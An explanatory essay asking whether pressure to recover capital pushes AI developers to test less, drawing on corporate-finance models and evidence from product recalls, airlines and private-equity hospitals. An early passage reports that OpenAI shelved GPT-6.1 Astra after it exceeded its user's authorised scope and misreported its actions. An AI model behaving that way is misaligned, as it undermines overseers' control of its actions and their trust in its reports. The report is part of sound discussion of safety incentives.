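# Does pressure to recover capital push AI developers to cut safety corners?

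## What the question means and how safety failures are counted

Capital-recovery pressure is the need to earn back an investment and the cost of financing it before the asset loses its value or the debt falls due. Airlines, carmakers and drug companies have long worked under it. It has become a safety question in artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable models spend very large sums on computing equipment that ages quickly, and they largely decide for themselves how long to test a model before selling it. The worry is that they will test less, or release models with known faults, to earn back what they spent. Most of the evidence on whether firms under such pressure sell less safe products comes from older industries.

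A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company trains a model on very large quantities of text and other data using many thousands of specialised chips, trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and sells access to it. Safety testing happens both during training and between training and release. Staff and outside experts check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They also try to defeat its safeguards and watch how it behaves when it works for long stretches on its own. Governments sometimes take part. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to the public in July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first restricted the model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time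 to assess its capabilities.

### A finished model and two more weeks of testing

In September 2026 OpenAI was close to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch was planned for October, only weeks after the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The new model then did worse than its predecessor on two internal tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and the other of how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI held the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model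 over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model at all.

Suppose a developer has a finished model and a $10 billion computing cluster that will be worth almost nothing in five years. A rival will probably release a comparable model next week, and the safety team asks for two more weeks. The cluster's falling value should play no part in the developer's decision. Spread evenly over five years, the loss is about $38 million a week, which makes the delay seem to cost $77 million even if the firm loses no customers.

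The $10 billion is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as factories, chips and data centres. The firm may have paid with its own funds or with debt, which is borrowed money that it must repay with interest on agreed dates. Leverage is the share of a firm's assets that it has financed with debt: if the cluster is all the firm owns and it borrowed $6 billion to buy it, its leverage is 60%. Once the firm has paid for the chips and cannot return them, their price is also a sunk cost, money already spent that no later decision can get back. (If it could resell the chips, only the loss on resale would be sunk.)

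Let K stand for that sunk cost, R for the revenue the model will bring in, H for the losses the firm expects to bear if the model causes harm (lawsuits, departing customers, emergency repairs), and T for the cost of two more weeks of testing. The firm compares two sums:

- release now: R(now) − H(now) − K
- test, then release: R(later) − H(later) − T − K

K appears in both lines, so it cancels. The firm should wait whenever the fall in expected losses, H(now) − H(later), exceeds the revenue it gives up plus the cost of the tests. If the delay forfeits $50 million of revenue and the tests cost $5 million, the firm should wait if doing so removes more than $55 million of expected losses, whether its cluster cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Interest and rent that the firm owes whether or not it waits also cancel. The chips don't have to sit idle during the two weeks either, since the firm can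 use them to serve its older models or train the next one.

Money already spent is a sunk cost and should not change a rational firm's next decision, so the need to recover capital explains nothing about safety until someone shows how past spending affects a present choice. Managers may irrationally chase their losses, but that is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence. The comparison also shows that a firm can test too little for a reason unrelated to capital. H includes only the losses that fall on the firm, so even a developer with no debts would have little financial reason to prevent harm it never pays for.

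Pressure to recover capital could affect safety through at least five channels. First, debt payments can push a firm to cut spending that pays off only after the next instalment is due. Debt can also change what safety is worth to the firm's owners, because they can lose no more than they invested. Second, a firm that wants more revenue from the same plant may run it harder and leave less time for maintenance and inspection. Third, competition can take away the sales that were supposed to repay the investment, and the firm may respond by lowering or raising safety, depending on what its customers can observe. Fourth, launching early brings in revenue sooner but leaves less time for testing, which matters most when the first seller gains a lasting advantage. Fifth, where repair after sale is cheap, as it often is with software, a firm may sell first and look for faults later.

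In the two-week example, competition and early launch affect R(now) − R(later), the revenue lost by waiting, while cheap repair lowers H(now), the expected losses from releasing at once. All three can influence a firm that has no debt and has already recovered the cost of all its chips. Evidence that rivals hurry one another therefore doesn't by itself show that pressure to recover capital has an effect.

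### Defects, recalls and the agencies that record them

To test any of these channels, researchers need to measure how safe a firm's products are. A defect is a fault in a product that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has found it. Researchers can't count undiscovered defects, so most studies count recalls. In a recall, a firm or regulator responds to a safety fault by acting to withdraw or repair products already sold.

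Three US agencies keep most of the records. One of them, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers vehicles and their equipment. Its *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines a safety defect as a problem that creates an unreasonable safety risk and that other vehicles of the same design could share. A sticking accelerator qualifies, but a dead radio or peeling paint does not. Faulty software also counts if it creates such a risk. In 2020, NHTSA administered nearly 900 recalls covering more than 55 million vehicles and other items.

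The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, medical devices and most food. It classifies recalls by danger, as FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains. A recall is Class I if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death, Class II if the product may cause temporary or reversible harm or the chance of serious harm is remote, and Class III if the product is unlikely to cause harm. The agency lists recalls in a weekly enforcement report.

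The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods such as furniture, appliances and toys. It requires a company to report a possible hazard within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, though a company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may first investigate, normally for no more than ten working days.

Official recalls include some products that are not dangerous and leave out some that are. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis reviewed some 500 documents and ten sets of recall data for *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, and their definition includes products that merely break a rule. Volkswagen, for example, recalled Jettas in 2017 because the identification number on the body did not match the plate near the windscreen, which endangered nobody. Recall law does not cover services, or aircraft, because companies rather than individuals buy them. An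 AI model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service than a good, so a developer that withdraws or patches a dangerous model adds nothing to the US recall statistics. This is one reason the evidence has to come from cars, devices and other physical products.

Recall counts also miss faults that a firm catches before sale. Under the FDA's rules, correcting a device that is still under the company's control is a "stock recovery", not a recall. By that standard, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would not have counted, even though researchers studying safety effort would want to observe such decisions.

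### Why recalls are an imperfect measure

The number of recalls depends on three things:

recalls ≈ defects made × chance of detection × chance that the firm acts

The relation is only approximate, since one recall can cover several defects and regulators occasionally force a recall, but it still shows how a count can mislead. Suppose two carmakers are the same size. One makes 50 defects and runs a thorough programme of inspections and complaint analysis, while the other makes 100 and does little to look for them. Both act on nine in ten of the defects that come to light.

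| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Defects made | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that the firm acts | 90% | 90% |
| Recalls | 36 | 27 |
| Defects left in use | 14 | 73 |

The careful firm issues recalls a third more often than the other firm, but its customers drive with about a fifth as many unrepaired defects, so ranking the two by recalls would make the careful firm look less safe.

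Comparing a firm with its own past has the same problem. Suppose financial pressure raises the careless firm's defects from 100 to 120 and lowers its willingness to act from 90% to 75%. It still announces 27 recalls (120 × 0.30 × 0.75), but defects left in use rise from 73 to 93. A researcher who looked only at recalls would report that pressure had no effect.

The second and third factors vary a good deal. Detection depends on manufacturers' tests and owners' complaints, and so partly on how many people a regulator employs to read the complaints. Consumer Reports says in a campaign petition, *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), that the CPSC has lost staff and capacity. Two months earlier, the agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, had described its enforcement results as "unprecedented" in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners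 Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Whoever is right, a change in the number of consumer-goods recalls in these years could reflect the agency's condition as much as the safety of the goods.

Firms mostly decide for themselves whether to act. Astvansh and colleagues found that NHTSA classed 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and December 2021 as "influenced" by the agency; at the FDA, the share the agency mandated or influenced was 0.34% from October 2002 to October 2020. Many reports to the CPSC end without corrective action because its staff conclude that the defect creates no substantial hazard. The law keeps most of the reports confidential.

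Astvansh and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate by Bromiley and Marcus, in 1981 dollars, of what a manufacturer gained by leaving a defect uncorrected in 1.5 million economy cars. The manufacturer saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million by not fixing the defect, made another $12.4 million to $20.1 million by launching earlier, and lost $23.6 million to $33.6 million to legal liabilities, for a net gain of roughly $5 million to $21 million. A recall would have cost at least $32.8 million in notices, parts, labour and similar direct expenses. That is more than the entire gain, so the firm had a strong reason to avoid a recall. The estimate is old and covers a single kind of car, but it shows why one cannot treat the decision to recall as a neutral measure of product quality.

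Research on managers does not settle the direction of the bias. In *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis note that scholars have interpreted recalls both as a sign of low quality and as an act of social responsibility. Managers who feel threatened, for example by activists attacking their products' safety, might recall more to show good faith or suppress recalls to avoid looking incompetent. The review found no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) of what causes recalls.

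### Association and natural experiment

Even a perfect measure of safety would not show what causes safety failures. Suppose that carmakers with high leverage recall more cars than those with low leverage. This association could mean that debt led the firms to neglect quality. But a costly recall could equally have forced them to borrow, or a slump in sales could have caused both the debt and the neglect. The same problem arises with AI. A developer that expects a race, in which being first brings a large extra reward, will buy more chips and also launch sooner, so heavy investment and hasty release would appear together even if neither caused the other.

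A natural experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. An event outside the firms' control raises the pressure on one group but not on a similar group. For example, banks might suddenly stop lending in a year when only some carmakers have large loans due. If recalls rise from 10 to 14 per firm among those carmakers and from 10 to 11 among the others, a researcher would attribute the extra three recalls per firm to the added pressure. This assumes that recalls would have changed by the same amount in both groups without that pressure, so a careful study checks whether they moved together in earlier years.

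The three extra recalls could still reflect worse cars, closer inspection or a greater willingness to recall. To narrow this down, researchers can look at injuries and owners' complaints, which a firm controls less easily than its own announcements. They can also look at dates. If the extra defects cluster in vehicles built during the squeeze, the trouble probably began in production. If the firm knew of a fault for months before it told anyone, the squeeze affected the decision to recall. Researchers can measure that delay in these two industries because, as Astvansh and colleagues point out, NHTSA and the FDA both provide data on when and how a firm first discovered a defect.

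## How debt and limited liability change the return on safety spending

Debt can make a safety measure unprofitable for a firm's owners even when the measure saves more than it costs. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million and its product has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the firm $80 million in damages, fines and lost customers. Spending $4 million on extra testing would reduce that chance to 3%.

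Without debt, the whole firm belongs to its owners, and their expected value is:

- test: 100 − 4 − (3% × 80) = 93.6
- don't test: 100 − (10% × 80) = 92

Testing leaves them 1.6 better off, so the firm tests.

Now suppose that the firm owes lenders 60, due after everyone knows whether there has been an accident. An accident would leave the firm with 16 if it had paid for the testing and 20 if it had not. Neither sum covers the debt, so the owners get nothing. They don't have to make up the shortfall either, because they have limited liability: they can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the firm causes. (Even the owners of a debt-free firm can ignore part of an accident that costs more than the whole firm is worth.) The indebted firm's owners therefore collect only if there is no accident:

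- test: 97% × (100 − 4 − 60) = 34.92
- don't test: 90% × (100 − 60) = 36

This time the firm skips the testing because its owners have less to lose. The tests would still cut the chance of an accident by seven percentage points. Without debt, that saves the owners 7% of 80, or 5.6. With a debt of 60, they have only 40 at stake, so it saves them 2.8, but they still bear nearly all the cost of the tests.

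| Debt | Owners' value if the firm tests | Owners' value if it does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60 | 92.00 | Test |
| 20 | 73.72 | 72.00 | Test |
| 40 | 54.32 | 54.00 | Test |
| 60 | 34.92 | 36.00 | Don't test |

The owners stop favoring testing when the debt passes about 45. Smaller debts do not deter them, and at 20 they gain slightly more from testing than they would with no debt, because the lenders would bear the cost of the tests if there were an accident. In more general theoretical work, Perla, Pflueger and Szkup (2024) isolated the effect of limited liability on investment and found that it also does not move steadily in one direction as debt grows, and that it varies between firms.

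Suppose the firm had earlier spent 500 on its plant. Subtracting 500 from every figure gives the owners −406.4 with the tests and −408 without them if the firm has no debt, or −465.08 and −464 if it owes 60. The gaps are the same as before, so the owners still want the tests if they paid the 500 themselves, but not if the firm borrowed part of it and still owes 60. In this example, past spending affects safety only through the debt that remains.

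Limited liability can also make a firm more aggressive towards its rivals. Brander and Lewis showed this in 1986 with a model that the teaching chapter *Capital Structure and the Product Market* works through. Two firms decide how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. The owners of an indebted firm disregard the outcomes in which it goes bankrupt, since they get nothing in those cases. An extra unit of output usually earns more when demand is strong, so owners who plan only for the better outcomes produce more. Each firm would gain by being the only one to borrow, but when both borrow, both produce more and earn less than if neither had. The model covers output, not safety, but these owners would also disregard an accident that bankrupts the firm.

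### Debt overhang and shortage of cash

Testing still creates 1.6 of value when the firm owes 60, but the lenders gain 2.68 and the owners, who decide whether to test, lose 1.08. The lenders' claim is worth 56 if the firm does not test (90% × 60 + 10% × 20) and 58.68 if it does (97% × 60 + 3% × 16).

Economists call this problem debt overhang: existing lenders would take so much of the gain from new spending that the owners refuse to pay for it. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, derived the rule that such owners follow. They spend only if

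increase in the firm's value > cost of the spending + gain to lenders

In the example the tests raise the firm's value by 5.6 before their cost, which is less than 4 + 2.68.

Myers's analysis covers any spending that a firm can choose to skip, including maintenance, research and staff training. Safety testing is also spending of this kind, and his analysis suggests that firms would cut it more than most other items. He showed that when spending makes a firm's value less variable, even more of the benefit goes to lenders, because they gain when the firm avoids a disaster but get no share of an unusually good year. By the same logic, owners may approve a project that loses money on average if it is risky enough. Also, if a firm will probably skip worthwhile spending next year, it is worth less and its debt is riskier today, which gives the owners less reason to spend now.

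A firm may also be unable to pay for tests that its owners want. Suppose it owes only 20, so testing would make the owners better off by 1.72, but it has 5 in the bank and must repay 3 this month. That leaves 2, and the tests cost 4. In the earlier comparison of releasing a model now or in two weeks, interest cancelled out because the firm owed it either way. That holds only while the firm can pay both the interest and the testers.

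The firm could try to raise the money from outside, but investors who can't judge whether the tests are worthwhile may refuse. Myers describes a company that borrows a moderate amount, runs into bad times and uses up its cash. Spending more might save the company, but it would have to issue new shares to raise the money. Because its bonds are now riskier than when it issued them, much of what the new shareholders put in would benefit the bondholders. A firm in financial distress, meaning one that is likely to miss payments on its debt, can therefore face both a cash shortage and debt overhang.

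### Reputation as a reward that comes later

Besides avoiding accidents, the firm may want a reputation for good products. Quality costs money now and brings in more later, when satisfied customers return and pay higher prices. Suppose that good quality costs an extra 4 this year and brings in an extra 5 next year. Ignoring interest, a firm that is certain to survive gains 1. A firm with a 70% chance of surviving expects only 3.5 in return for its 4, so it cuts quality. The firm breaks even if its chance of survival is 80%.

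Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can lower a firm's value by making its promises of high quality less credible. Customers who know a firm is in financial trouble can foresee that it will be tempted to cut corners, so they may refuse to pay for quality they can't check. The firm would then lose revenue even before it cut any corners.

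A firm close to default may cut quality to find cash for its lenders. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013), in *Firms' Leverage and Export Quality*, quote Maksimovic and Titman's description of this as "an involuntary loan from consumers", which the firm repays through lower revenue once its reputation has suffered. For example, a firm that saves 4 this year and loses 5 next year is borrowing from its customers at 25% interest. A firm that can't borrow elsewhere may accept that high rate.

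How well this theory fits safety depends on how soon customers discover faults. Buyers can judge some kinds of quality before or soon after buying, but a hidden safety fault may take years to show. A firm that doubts it will survive that long has little reason to prevent the fault.

Maksimovic and Titman also found the opposite result for firms whose assets have a high salvage value, meaning the price they would fetch if the firm closed. Debt may make these firms' promises of quality more believable. A plausible reason is that debt makes it less profitable for the owners to cheat customers and then close the firm. The owners of a debt-free firm could sell shoddy goods at the old price for a year, close the business, and keep the 70 that its buildings fetch. If the firm owes lenders 60, the owners keep only 10 of that, so they may do better by protecting the firm's reputation. This effect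 depends on the assets holding their value, as buildings often do and specialised electronics often don't.

### Assets that lose value quickly

Fast-ageing equipment can discourage testing even in a firm with no debt, because it makes waiting expensive. Suppose the debt-free firm's entire value, 100, comes from one machine, and the tests delay the firm's sales by a month, during which the machine earns nothing. The interest rate is 10% a year. Before counting the delay, the owners gained 1.6 from testing.

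| How the machine ages | Cost of a month's delay | Owners' gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| It wears out only with use | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It earns evenly for five years, then is worthless | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Its earnings halve every year | 6.4 | −4.8 |

When safety tests delay a machine's use by a month, the cost depends on how the machine loses value. If it wears out only with use, the firm earns the same amount a month later and loses only the interest. If it becomes obsolete on a fixed date, the firm permanently loses a month of sales. If its earnings are also falling, the lost month is the one that would have earned the most. The same tests can therefore be worth doing in the first case but not in the other two.

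The cost of the delay is lost revenue. The machine's purchase price and falling resale value don't affect this cost, as with the computing cluster in the earlier example. If the machine can make last year's product during the delay, the firm loses only the difference between what the new and old products earn.

This depreciation can add to the pressure from debt. Firms tend to match the length of their loans to the life of their assets, which Myers's theory helps to explain. A company that borrows to buy short-lived equipment may therefore face both early repayment dates and a high cost of delay.

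### Why lenders and valuable franchises may favour safety

Lenders can offer to forgive part of a firm's debt if it runs the tests. In the example with a debt of 60, they could reduce the debt to 58. Both sides would gain, with the owners expecting 36.86 instead of 36 and the lenders 56.74 instead of 56.

The owners have a reason to commit to testing even before they borrow. If we ignore interest, lenders who expect no testing will advance 56 in return for a promise to repay 60, while lenders who trust the firm to test will advance 58.68. Owners who can't convince lenders that they will test therefore receive 2.68 less at the start, and later gain only 1.08 by skipping the tests. Myers argued that this is why firms willingly accept covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on dividends, and monitoring by their lenders.

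Refinancing gives lenders another way to influence the firm. Myers pointed out that a loan due before the firm makes its spending decision does not distort that decision. A firm that relies on short loans must satisfy its lenders at each renewal, when they can examine its condition and refuse to lend again. Harris and Raviv (1990), in *Capital Structure and the Informational Role of Debt*, modelled managers who want to keep control and would rather not reveal bad news. In their model, debt disciplines managers because creditors can force the firm into liquidation if it defaults. Debt also gives investors information that the managers would have withheld.

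Lenders seem to monitor companies more intensively when the companies' assets would fetch little in liquidation, as Kermani and Ma (2020) found in *Two Tales of Debt*. In Maksimovic and Titman's theory, debt can help a firm's reputation for quality, but not if the firm has a low salvage value, so close monitoring of such firms may offset some of the harm. According to *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, a long record of repayment can remove the conflict between owners and lenders, while new borrowers have the worst incentives and are the most likely to face covenants and extra monitoring.

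This discipline depends on what lenders can see. Managers know more than lenders about whether a test is worthwhile, and Myers noted that managers serve shareholders by playing down the test's value. He thought no sane lawyer would try to write a contract requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". A limit on dividends would stop the owners from taking out the 4 they save on testing, but the managers could still spend it on a riskier product.

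Lenders' interest in being repaid can also differ from customers' interests. In the model in *Corporate Leverage and Product Differentiation Strategy* (Arping and Lóránth, 2006), the threat of liquidation makes managers hand over cash that they would otherwise divert to themselves. But creditors ignore the harm to customers, who lose the supplier that services their product. Customers foresee this and pay less, especially for an unusual product that other companies would find hard to service. If the firm closes, there may also be nobody left to repair a safety defect. So lenders are likely to press for tests that protect the firm's ability to repay, but have little reason to press for tests that only protect outsiders.

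Owners may choose to test without pressure if they have a valuable franchise, meaning future profits that the firm can earn only if it survives. Suppose that a strong brand makes the firm worth 120 instead of 100, and that it still owes 60. An accident would still bankrupt it, and the owners would lose the brand along with everything else. They would choose to test, because they now expect 97% × (120 − 4 − 60) = 54.32 if the firm tests and 90% × (120 − 60) = 54 if it does not. The franchise has the same effect as paying off 20 of the debt. But it may discourage testing if the future profits depend on launching before a rival, because the delay then puts those profits at risk.

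### What each theory predicts

If limited liability and debt overhang reduce safety spending, safety should worsen with leverage mainly among firms that might default. These firms are likely to neglect rare faults that could ruin them more than frequent faults that cause small losses, since the owners still pay for any loss that leaves the firm solvent. They might also cut testing while they have plenty of cash, or even while they pay dividends. New capital that made their debt safe should restore the spending.

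If a shortage of cash is the cause instead, cuts should cluster in firms with little money in the bank and in the months before a large payment, and should ease once the firm has paid or found new funds. Recalls also use up cash, so such a firm might both make more defective products and be slower to recall them. If firms cut quality because they have less reason to protect their reputation, hidden quality should fall before observable quality does, especially in firms that may not survive until customers discover the difference. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, tested a version of this theory by looking at whether supermarkets keep goods in stock, a kind of quality that shoppers notice at once.

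Depreciation should push firms to hurry whether or not they have debt. The effect should be strongest soon after new equipment arrives, and weaker where the equipment can earn money on older products during a delay. If two firms had the same equipment, debts and cash, and one hurried more only because it had paid more for the equipment, that would be evidence that sunk costs were influencing its managers.

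If monitoring by lenders makes firms more careful, a firm that borrows from an attentive bank should be safer than an equally indebted firm that nobody monitors. If firms invest in safety to protect their future profits, or franchise value, safety should worsen when a firm's expected profits collapse, even if it borrows nothing more.

The theories conflict most directly when a firm's loans are about to fall due. The lender-discipline theory predicts that a firm will be most careful just before it refinances, while the cash-shortage theory predicts that it will cut corners then. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) examines this using recalls among firms that had large debts due when the financial crisis began.

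## Debt, financial distress and recalls

Kini and colleagues found that US firms with higher leverage, or a higher likelihood of financial distress, were more likely to issue a recall. These firms also recalled products more often and for more severe faults.

The same economists described their data in an earlier draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013). They collected 816 recalls that listed companies in more than 60 industries announced between 2006 and 2010: 139 of vehicles, 356 of food, drugs and medical devices, and 321 of consumer goods. They measured distress with the Altman Z-score, which combines accounting ratios to estimate how close a firm is to bankruptcy. In this preliminary work, leverage and distress were both associated with more recalls.

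An association of this kind could arise because careful firms avoid debt. *Contracting with nonfinancial stakeholders and corporate capital structure* found that manufacturers with more generous warranties had lower leverage. A firm that expects to pay for its own faulty goods may build them more carefully and also borrow less.

### Shocks to cash flow and debts due in the crisis

To better test whether debt causes recalls, Kini and colleagues used two natural experiments in which outside events cut cash flow across a whole industry. A firm with little debt can absorb such a loss, while one with large interest payments has to make up the shortfall. If debt does cause recalls, they should rise more among indebted firms after the loss.

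This kind of test still can't fully isolate the effect of debt, because the firms chose how much to borrow before the shock. The heaviest borrowers may also have had older factories or weaker managers, and might have coped badly with the loss of cash even if they had owed nothing.

Kini and colleagues also looked at how much debt each firm had due when the financial crisis began. Firms with more debt due were more likely to recall products and did so more often. A company that took out a ten-year loan in 1998 could not have known that 2008 would be a bad year to refinance, so when a firm's debt falls due is closer to chance than how much it owes in total. The result is consistent with firms cutting corners when they run short of cash. If an approaching renewal made firms careful, we would expect the opposite, but that theory assumes lenders are willing to renew, and in the crisis many were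 not.

It seems unlikely that indebted firms issued more recalls because they had become more willing to admit faults. Recalls cost cash, and a firm that had become more scrupulous would probably add minor recalls, not severe ones. Timing is a more serious problem, because a firm may announce a recall in 2009 for a product it built in 2006, before the squeeze, and faults it created during the squeeze may not be discovered for years.

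A typical recall costs too little to bankrupt a healthy firm, so limited liability explains ordinary recalls poorly unless the firm is already close to default. In the 2013 draft, the recalling firm's shares fell by an average of 1.72%, or about $286 million, over the eleven days around the announcement, and its main suppliers' shares fell by 1.23%. Allen (2023) found, in the doctoral thesis *Are There Invisible Hands in Controlling Product Quality and Protecting the Environment?*, that shares fell further when the recall was mandatory and when the defect was more severe. A shortage of cash explains ordinary recalls better than limited liability does, as does doubt about whether the firm will survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

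The draft also linked recalls to factors other than debt. Firms that spent more on research had fewer recalls, while firms with a wide pay gap between the chief executive and the next rank of managers had more. Recalls were also more common among firms with larger market shares and in more concentrated industries. The economists attributed this to market power, since a firm with few rivals can let quality slip and keep its customers. But a firm with a large market share also sells more products that could be recalled, and the economists adjusted for size using stock-market value, which is only a rough guide to how many products a firm sells. The main findings of the 2017 article concern firms' finances, so the result on market power has less support than the result on debt.

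### Long loans, short loans and weak courts

The type of debt seems to matter as well as the amount. Allen found more recalls among firms with more long-term debt and fewer among firms with more short-term debt. He attributes this to the discipline that short-term lenders impose. He found the same pattern in firms' violations of environmental rules, so it probably isn't an artifact of the recall data.

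For long-term debt, Allen also compared matched firms before and after an outside event, and the results suggest that the debt contributed to the recalls. The finding on short-term debt is more open to doubt because firms choose how long to borrow for, and a firm that is confident in its products may be more willing to take loans it has to renew every year.

Allen's result and the crisis test, in which debts about to fall due were associated with more recalls, could both hold for the same firm, even though they seem to conflict. A ten-year bond that matures in 2008 is long-term debt, so its holders have had no renewal at which to inspect the firm for a decade. It is also a large debt that falls due when few lenders will refinance it. Frequent renewal may make firms careful while they can still borrow, but leave them desperate during a credit crisis.

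The 2013 draft also reports that firms had fewer recalls when institutions that hold large stakes for long periods owned more of their shares. Close attention from investors may therefore reduce recalls, whether those investors are lenders or shareholders.

Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, found that more heavily indebted manufacturers had more product failures in the United States but fewer in China. They attribute the difference to how strictly each country makes borrowers pay. Where creditors can do little to a firm that defaults, a struggling firm can keep investing and leave them with the risk. In the United States default is costly, so a struggling firm cuts investment to avoid it. The US figures come from ordinary years, which suggests the link between leverage and failures isn't confined to financial crises.

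The explanation is plausible, but China and the United States differ in much more than debt enforcement. Chinese banks may favour well-connected companies, for example, and the two countries' regulators may not be equally good at finding faults. A comparison of two countries can't separate these causes, but it does show that one shouldn't assume the American pattern holds everywhere.

### Empty shelves and lost bags

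Other researchers have measured quality directly instead of using recalls. Matsa used the records behind the US consumer price index, for which government employees visit shops every month to note the prices of particular items and record any they can't find. Matsa combined these records with data on supermarkets' borrowing and found that taking on high leverage led to more missing items.

Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, puts the increase in out-of-stock items at 8 to 9%, so a shop that used to lack 50 of every 1,000 items would now lack about 54. It also reports that Safeway took out several loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. The cut saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimated that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million because some disappointed customers would shop elsewhere.

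If supermarkets let quality fall where shoppers can see it, firms might be even quicker to neglect a hidden hazard. But the threat of lawsuits may protect spending on safety, whereas shoppers don't sue a supermarket for running out of a product.

Airlines provide a comparison between owing money and having to pay it now. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, measured the quality of US airlines' service by how often they mishandled baggage and whether their flights ran on time. Quality fell when an airline was in financial distress, but it was higher in bankruptcy than in distress.

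US law allows a bankrupt airline to keep flying while a court holds off its creditors. The improvement in service during bankruptcy suggests that airlines had been saving money to meet their payments. If the size of the debt were the problem, service should have been at its worst in bankruptcy. Court supervision or a new business plan could also have helped. Phillips and Sertsios also found that distressed airlines priced more aggressively, which they interpret as an attempt to win revenue quickly.

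The airline results are good evidence that financial distress changes behaviour, but weak evidence that it makes flying more dangerous, because they concern late flights and lost suitcases rather than accidents. An airline might spend less on baggage handlers while protecting maintenance, where regulators check its work and a crash could destroy the business.

### Hospitals bought with borrowed money

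Research on hospitals measures injuries to people. Private equity firms buy companies with money from investors and lenders and often sell them within three to seven years. Miller's *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital* explains that the buyer typically puts in a little cash and borrows the rest, using the hospital's land and buildings as collateral. The hospital then has to earn enough to repay the loan.

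*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not. It used 2009 to 2019 claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to count harms during hospital stays that Medicare considers preventable, such as falls and certain infections.

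After the purchase, these harms rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, or 25.4%, relative to the other hospitals. Falls rose by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein) rose by 37.7%, even though the purchased hospitals placed 16.2% fewer lines.

The share of patients who died in hospital, by contrast, fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the other hospitals, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the purchased hospitals were treating slightly younger, lower-risk patients. These hospitals also transferred 12.2% more patients elsewhere, and deaths after a transfer don't count against the first hospital. The fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence of better care.

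La Forgia and McDevitt (2025), in *How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services*, think readers have made too much of the 25% figure. The harms are rare, so a hospital with 5,000 admissions would see only about 2.3 more a year. Kannan and colleagues reported in a supplement that a different statistical method lowers the increase from 4.6 to 3.0 per 10,000 admissions. Only 17 of the purchased hospitals supplied data for the full three years before and after the sale.

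The critics also found that the rate of falls at the purchased hospitals stayed at 6.8 per 10,000 stays, while the rate at the other hospitals dropped from 8.7 to 6.9. The reported 27.3% is a relative increase that arose because the other hospitals improved and the purchased ones did not, perhaps because they had less room to improve. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but it applies less well to infections after surgery, which doubled at the purchased hospitals from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 and fell at the others, though there were too few operations for the adjusted difference to be statistically significant. McDevitt discloses relationships with organisations that promote or hold private equity in health care, and La Forgia has worked with him on projects that an industry group supported.

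A later study of largely the same period found more deaths. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that emergency departments at 49 purchased hospitals had seven more deaths per 10,000 visits than expected from a comparison with other hospitals, a rise of 13%. The purchased hospitals had cut salary spending in those departments by 18% and their total full-time staff by 11.6%. The researchers think the cuts probably explain the additional deaths. But the hospitals also cut salary spending in intensive care by 16%, and mortality there did not differ significantly from that at other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

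Findings from the rest of health care are mixed. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang, McDevitt and colleagues, 2022) found that deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 1.4 percentage points after private equity firms bought hospitals, with no significant change for four other conditions. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary-care practices.

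La Forgia and McDevitt also count the results in a 2023 review by Borsa and colleagues. Of 27 studies of quality, 21 found at least some harm and 12 at least some benefit. Eight studies looked at patients' health, and only the three on nursing homes found harm. Private-equity-owned nursing homes put more resources into some aspects of care, but only after the government began to publish star ratings based on those aspects. This is what one would expect if firms spend on quality that customers can observe.

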